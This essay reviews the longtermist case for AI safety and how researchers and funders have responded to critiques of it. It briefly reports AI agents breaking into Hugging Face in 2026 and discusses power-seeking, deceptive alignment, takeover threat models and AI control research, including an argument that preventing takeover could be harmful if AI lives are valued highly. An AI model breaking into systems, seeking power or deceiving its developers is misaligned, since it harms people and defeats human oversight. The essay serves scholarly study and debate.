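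Trade protects the weaker party only while the stronger one gains more by buying than by taking. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 took what they wanted with no legal right to it. Barnett also argued that GPT-4's good behaviour suggested alignment would be fairly easy, and that people could use each aligned system to help align a slightly smarter one. One critic replied that researchers had already tried such a chain, and that it helped with chess puzzles but not with training a chatbot's reward model. The incidents of 2026 make Barnett's optimism harder to share, though they don't show that his moral views are mistaken.

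His position does raise a problem for longtermists who want a long pause. They justify the losses to living people by the vast number of people who could exist later. But if those future people matter only because happy lives are good, happy AIs might be just as good. A longtermist can answer that AIs may not be conscious, or that humanity's continuation is valuable in itself. Either answer adds a premise that isn't in the expected-value calculation.

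### The premises that set the direction

How long it is worth delaying superintelligence depends on whose lives count and on what else threatens them. Superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers, so waiting has a downside even for someone who cares only about the long run. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed that downside against the risk of launching, and was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent.

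The next table assumes a starting risk of 20% that research can cut by a tenth every year. Its third row uses the Stern Review's 0.1% yearly chance of extinction for the other dangers and assumes that a successful launch would end them.

| Who counts, and what a year's delay costs | Launch once the risk falls to | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now; 2.5% of them die | 19% | 8 months |
| People alive now; 0.8% of them die | 6% | 11 years |
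| All future people; a 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes | 1% | 29 years |
| All future people; one billionth of the future | 1 in 100 million | 160 years |

If research made no progress, waiting would be pointless in every row, and the choice would be between launching at once and never launching. A longtermist who expects little from research should therefore look for ways to speed it up before asking for a longer pause.

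Whether AIs can have good lives decides if a takeover is a loss at all for a total utilitarian. Let *a* be the expected value of a future controlled by AIs, as a share of the value of one controlled by people. Work that prevents a takeover then saves

**Δ*p* × (1 − *a*) × *V***

lives' worth of value. If AIs feel nothing and leave no room for anyone who does, *a* is zero and the usual calculation stands. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious figures, AI safety then saves a life for $1, and even if *a* is 90% the cost rises only to $10. If AIs would suffer, *a* is negative and the work is worth more than the usual calculation suggests. But if *a* is above 100%, the same formula makes preventing a takeover harmful, however well the work succeeds.

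On a person-affecting view, creating happy AIs is not a gain, so it cannot justify replacing people who want to live. The loss from delaying AI is also greatest on this view.

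## How AI safety researchers have responded to these critiques

Critics of the longtermist case often complain that the AI safety field ignores them, while people in the field reply that they invite criticism and even pay for it. Both can be right, because a critique can be invited or published without anyone answering its arguments. Even if someone does answer them, readers may not change their estimates, and researchers and funders may not change what they do.

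Nearly all the recorded replies come from philosophers, funders and forum writers who belong to the effective altruism movement or work closely with it. Researchers who build and test AI systems have said much less, and it would be a mistake to attribute one group's answers to the other.

### Thorstad's reception

David Thorstad began criticising longtermism as part of his job. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's podcast on medicine and public health, he said that he took a research post at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2020, on a contract that required him to spend half his time on longtermism. He wrote papers about it, gave talks to effective altruists, and came to prefer the movement's work on poverty and health. The institute kept publishing his work after he left for Vanderbilt University, including the working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show*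 (Thorstad 2024). Pierson and Gibert, who started their podcast with a grant from effective altruists, said that many in the movement regard him as one of its best critics.

Thorstad's arguments also got serious replies. The EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, has a page for his blog series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, and Toby Ord disputed the paper behind it in the comments. Thorstad's 2022 paper on the time of perils won $1,000 in a contest for criticism of the movement. The judges complained that it didn't address the concrete reasons for and against its assumptions, and gave another $1,000 to the top comment on it, which did.

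It is harder to find anyone whose estimate Thorstad changed. In October 2025 he told the AI safety podcaster Jacob Haimes that people usually answer his paper on the singularity hypothesis in one of two ways. Some say that nobody claimed AI progress would keep accelerating, only that AI would become very capable. Thorstad thinks they are swapping the original hypothesis for a weaker one. Others agree that the hypothesis was poorly supported but say they now have better reasons to worry, and he has some sympathy for them. A few people have instead built models to defend the hypothesis.

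Researchers can give either of the common answers without lowering their estimates of risk. Some people may have dropped the singularity hypothesis because of critics like Thorstad, but Thorstad thinks it was already losing popularity when he wrote his paper.

Thorstad wants donors to spend more on problems such as poverty and disease. According to Pierson and Gibert, Open Philanthropy increased its grants for global catastrophic risks by 700% between 2019 and 2022. Most of that increase came before Thorstad's main papers, so it can't have been a response to them. Haimes estimates that in 2024 Open Philanthropy still gave about twice as much to global health as to AI safety. No funder seems to have said publicly that Thorstad's work led it to change a grant.

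### Carlsmith and his critics

Open Philanthropy asked Thorstad and eleven others to review Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, and planned to pass their answers to Carlsmith so that he could improve the next version. One review, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner 2021), argues that rival AI systems would keep one another in check, much as society restrains Amazon, and that if one of them got out of hand, the US Navy could intercept its computer hardware supplies.

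Carlsmith replied that chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans as a group, even though no single human rules the world and people constantly compete with one another. He also thought that many AI systems might be misaligned at once simply because nobody had worked out how to align any of them.

He took the reviews seriously, but he later raised his own estimate of the risk, which moved it further above the reviewers' median.

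In a later dispute, criticism affected Carlsmith's argument more than his estimate of the risk. He wrote that arguments for AI risk rarely consider the trade-offs an AI system would face before trying to seize power, and that his own report was "somewhat guilty" of this. A pseudonymous reader, whose comment appears in *All of accountability's Comments + Replies*, complained that Carlsmith had cited none of the several people who had already made versions of this point, naming Thorstad, Matthew Barnett and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Gallow had observed in 2023 that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but that he was unlikely to try to become one because he valued the time it would take more than the money.

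In reply to a reader's complaint, Carlsmith said that his report did discuss how to make power-seeking a bad bet for an AI system. He gave the example of hiring a contractor who wants money for himself. An employer can pay the contractor for the work and keep him away from the company's bank account, and engineers could limit an AI system's options and incentives in similar ways. But Carlsmith also called the report's discussion of instrumental convergence one of its weakest parts, acknowledged that many people had criticised it over the years, and added some citations. The reader then retracted the complaint and apologised for an "unfair attack".

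The apology went further than it needed to, because the reader had misdescribed the report, but the reader was right that the earlier critics deserved a mention. Carlsmith said that their objections had helped clarify his view, as had other work such as research on controlling AI systems that nobody can fully trust. He now thinks there is no very clean argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking from systems that couldn't take over easily, only a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover gets easier. He still thinks something close to the original argument works for systems that could take over very easily in many different ways.

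This is the best evidence that outside criticism has changed the beliefs of anyone in the field. But Carlsmith wrote the report as an analyst for a funder, so it is not evidence about technical researchers.

### "Democratising Risk"

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had a much harder time publishing their critique, *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. They focused on what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered the field's original and most influential one, and objected that it mixes moral values into the analysis of risk. For example, someone who cares most about freedom or equality might not agree that a future without industry would waste humanity's potential.

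In a forum post also titled *Democratising Risk*, Cremer described what happened before the paper was published. It had 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Many effective altruists read it carefully and improved its arguments. Others, often senior scholars, tried to stop it, largely because they feared it would offend funders. They warned in private that people who criticised the movement's central figures might be unable to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether these fears were justified, but they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Some people who agreed with the paper asked them to keep that agreement private.

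The funders' public responses were friendly. William MacAskill said he was sorry for what the two critics had gone through and offered to fund detailed criticism of longtermism. A commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had warned of angry funders didn't speak for the organisation. The head of EA Funds, another grantmaker, said it was interested in paying for critiques.

Several readers also answered the arguments. One thought Cremer and Kemp's paper tried to cover too much and often asserted its case without arguing for it. Many longtermists want to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Cremer and Kemp had said it was unclear why this would work better than simple bans, a remark the reader found "egregious". The reader also complained that the paper never mentioned how hard it is to represent future generations in a democracy.

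The same reader also argued that funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong arguments that would cause harm if people believed them, but said this paper was no reason to cut anyone's funding. Others objected strongly, and one said that if extreme versions of this view turned out to be common among effective altruists, that would be a reason to take the paper's claims more seriously.

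Cremer (2023), in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, explained that she and her co-author had hoped to make room for other approaches in a field that effective altruists funded and ran. The forum post had also called for structural changes, such as breaking up the largest funding bodies, protecting whistleblowers and giving ordinary members more say over grants. MacAskill's offer met the request to fund critical work, but it did not change who controlled the rest of the money.

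### Prizes for criticism

In 2022 effective altruists held the contest in which Thorstad won his $1,000. In *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming*, Lizka, Joshua and Fin (2022) argued that the movement probably gets less good criticism than it needs and that it should welcome scrutiny from outside experts. *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* praised the organisers for paying for public criticism at all, but urged readers to notice what the organisers had announced they would not reward.

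The organisers received 341 entries and gave $120,000 to 31 of them. The top prizes went to Alex Bates for two analyses of the cost-effectiveness models used by GiveWell and other effective altruists ($25,000), to Jennifer Lin for a review of a standard forecast of AI progress ($20,000), and to Lukas Gloor for an essay on population ethics ($20,000). Gloor's essay is the most relevant to the longtermist case. He argues that everyone must meet a minimal standard of decency towards others, but that beyond this, people are largely free to choose what to do. If he is right, a person can decline to put the far future first without making a moral mistake.

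Lifland won $1,000 for an essay on whether the case for reducing existential risk depends on caring about future people, and Pettigrew won the same amount for one on what risk aversion implies for extinction. The judges thought Lifland had made his points more strongly than such rough numbers justified, and they found some of Pettigrew's premises unconvincing.

Another winner, Michael Nielsen, described a habit he called "EA judo", in which effective altruists answer a valid criticism by saying that the critic has only helped them do good more effectively. This habit could keep such contests from weakening the ideas they are meant to test. Several judges used the phrase repeatedly after reading his essay. The judges explained what they liked and disliked about the winning essays, but their praise does not necessarily mean that they changed any of their estimates.

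The next year, the AI worldviews contest came closer to testing whether criticism changes minds. Open Philanthropy (2023), now called Coefficient Giving, offered $225,000 for essays that might influence its views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The judges' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe, assuming AGI arrives by 2070, already ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

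*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported 135 entries, and most of the six winners were sceptical about AI risk or rapid progress. One essay that won $50,000 argued that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. Another, which won $37,500, estimated a less than 1% chance that deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals, would arise by default. Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks, and called the results the best recent challenge to its own view of AI.

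A reader asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Jason Schukraft answered that the winning essays had not moved even the judges "a ton", and that a contest for the best challenges would naturally reward people more sceptical than the judges. Another reader was upset that a major funder seemed to be growing less worried about AI just as the problem became urgent, a small example of the disapproval people can face for changing their minds in public. Readers also asked which arguments had persuaded which judges, but Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published an answer.

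Open Philanthropy responded to these critiques by funding the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project on why worried experts and sceptics disagree about AI risk. It had recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute in December 2022. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31, yet neither group's views moved much towards the other's.

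The worldviews contest also covered only part of the longtermist argument. Its questions were about the timing and danger of AI, so an essay showing that the future is worth far less than Greaves and MacAskill suppose would have been off topic.

### What technical researchers have said

AI safety experts have criticised their own field, but mostly on other grounds. Between March 2023 and February 2024, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked experts for their own opinions on the big mistakes the community had made. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the 17 interviewees named mistakes including relying too much on abstract reasoning, being insular and neglecting policy. Thorstad also thinks the field speculates too much, but a researcher can make that complaint while believing that the future is vast, or without having any opinion about it.

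Much of the technical work doesn't require a view about the far future. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems, including how to stop a system from causing harmful side effects and from exploiting badly designed rewards. An engineer can work on all five without estimating how many people will be alive in a million years, although *Mind the Gap!* also says that effective altruism has heavily influenced the field's direction.

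*Mind the Gap!* also analysed the network of researchers behind more than 6,000 papers and found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly keep to their own groups, with only fragile links between them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's problems by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but may have lost some of academia's strengths. Critiques published in philosophy journals may therefore never reach these researchers.

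Technical researchers often address doubts about AI risk with experiments. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology paper, examines how these researchers make speculative dangers concrete, for instance by building a small artificial version of a danger or showing that a feared behaviour is possible. Such experiments can help answer Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking, but they can't show how long humanity will last if it survives AI. Researchers who settle questions with experiments may have little to say about his other papers.

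### The field as an "epistemic community"

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the field sustains its beliefs. They examined online forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, a study based on close observation of a community.

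Ahmed and colleagues concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Recruitment and research reinforce each other. In their hypothetical example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the community's forums after work. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Ahmed and colleagues also found that members rely heavily on trust and reputation and risk groupthink. They also reviewed public criticism of the community and found that the community had kept its influence.

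If prize competitions help to hold the community together, contests for criticism may do the same. The organisers choose the question and the judges, so critics who want the prize money have to answer that question and persuade those judges. This could explain why critics get many replies but change little, though the same would happen if their arguments were bad.

The study is about how the community maintains itself, so it was not designed to measure how often criticism changes minds. It also leaves out parallel groups such as AI ethics researchers, who may depend just as much on reputation and shared assumptions.

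The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. In an interview published as *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix 2024), the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, said they had looked for papers that were struggling to get published. They arranged a "supportive peer review" in which contributors reviewed one another's work, because they thought earlier reviewers had discouraged authors from criticising people in computing. They may have been right, but reviewers who share an author's outlook are less likely to catch weak claims, and critics make the same objection to AI safety.

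Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix that the team chose the subject in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field. Some professors took grants from his foundation without asking about the ideas behind the money. Ahmed had also met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who said they liked the community but didn't share all its beliefs. These are only anecdotes, but they support the view that people can join the field, or take its money, without accepting longtermism.

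A LessWrong post of the paper's abstract and introduction drew three comments, none of which discussed whether the findings were true. One reader said the main point was hard to find, the person who had posted it explained that someone else had written the paper, and the third comment was about formatting. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* treated the study more favourably, and proposed a code of conduct under which researchers would share their materials publicly so that outsiders could check their claims. According to Princeton CITP, the research centre that hosted the team, its members have also been studying how alignment researchers work, which might give better evidence about technical staff.

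### Why so little changed

Cremer and Kemp's experience is the strongest evidence that social and financial pressure protects the field's assumptions. Haimes estimates that Open Philanthropy supplied about $136 million of the roughly $180 million spent on AI safety in 2024. Dependence on a funder can create this pressure even if the funder punishes no one. The scholars who tried to stop *Democratising Risk*, for example, seem to have acted on their own guesses about what funders would think.

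In a later forum debate, one effective altruist asked which critics, apart from Cremer and Kemp, had suffered serious consequences. Someone replied that people too frightened to publish leave no examples to point to. That is true, but it also means that published critiques can't show how common the fear is. Thorstad, a persistent critic, was able to work and publish inside the movement's institutions, though he now has a university job that doesn't depend on them.

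Critics and researchers also use different venues. Thorstad told Haimes that he wrote about the singularity hypothesis partly because excellent philosophers had defended it in print. He said forum posts and online chats didn't meet the standard he wanted to respond to. Many safety researchers publish on forums, so each side can miss the other's best work. But this doesn't explain cases where the two sides engaged with each other and still disagreed, as they did over Carlsmith's report and in the Forecasting Research Institute's project.

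People may also have read the critiques and think they are wrong. Some of their replies are good. The contest judges reasonably criticized Thorstad's 2022 paper for saying very little about whether AI itself could end the time of perils. Masrani's claim that the expected values are undefined also drew strong replies. A good reply justifies leaving an estimate unchanged, so unchanged estimates don't prove that anyone is closed-minded.

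Many researchers may also not need the longtermist premise that these critiques attack. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that effective altruists have recently turned towards AI and towards arguments that don't depend on longtermism. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone alive can accept all his calculations about the far future and keep working on AI safety. His doubts about AI power-seeking are harder to set aside, because a lower probability of catastrophe also weakens the case for protecting people alive today.

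If this explanation is right, critiques of the probability should have more effect than critiques of the future's value. The record loosely fits that prediction. Carlsmith revised an argument about power-seeking, and Open Philanthropy gave $300,000 in prizes for work on the timing and danger of AI. Thorstad's argument about the future's value and the comment rebutting it each earned $1,000. Gloor's $20,000 prize for population ethics is an exception.

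Different answers to the following questions would support different explanations.

| Explanation | Have researchers read the critiques? | Do readers lower their estimates? | Would a lower estimate change their work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and financial pressure | Often | In private, but not in public | Only if they felt free to act on it |
| Different venues | Rarely | Often, once they read them | Often |
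| Readers judge the critiques wrong | Often | Rarely | Often |
| Researchers don't need the premise | It makes little difference | It makes little difference | Rarely |

A confidential survey could cover what researchers have read and what they would do if they came to believe that the future was small. An experiment would measure changes of mind better. Researchers could each read a randomly assigned paper (a critique of power-seeking, a critique of the future's value or something unrelated) and give private estimates before and after. The organisers could then ask each person for permission to publish their answers by name. If many estimates fell but the people who lowered theirs were unusually reluctant to be named, that would be good evidence of pressure. If estimates didn't fall and readers independently identified the same faulty step, the critique would probably be wrong.

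Funders could provide other evidence from their own records. They could compare applications from public critics with similar ones from people who had never criticised the movement, although this would miss critics who were afraid to apply. They could also publish judges' estimates before and after every contest, which would cost almost nothing.

The simplest explanation for technical researchers' silence about the size of the future is that their work doesn't depend on it. That explanation is weaker for a funder choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, because the value of the future should affect its decision unless it thinks the risk is high enough to make AI safety the better choice for people alive today. Nobody has collected the evidence needed to tell whether funders have rejected Thorstad's arguments on their merits or have had too little reason to take them seriously.
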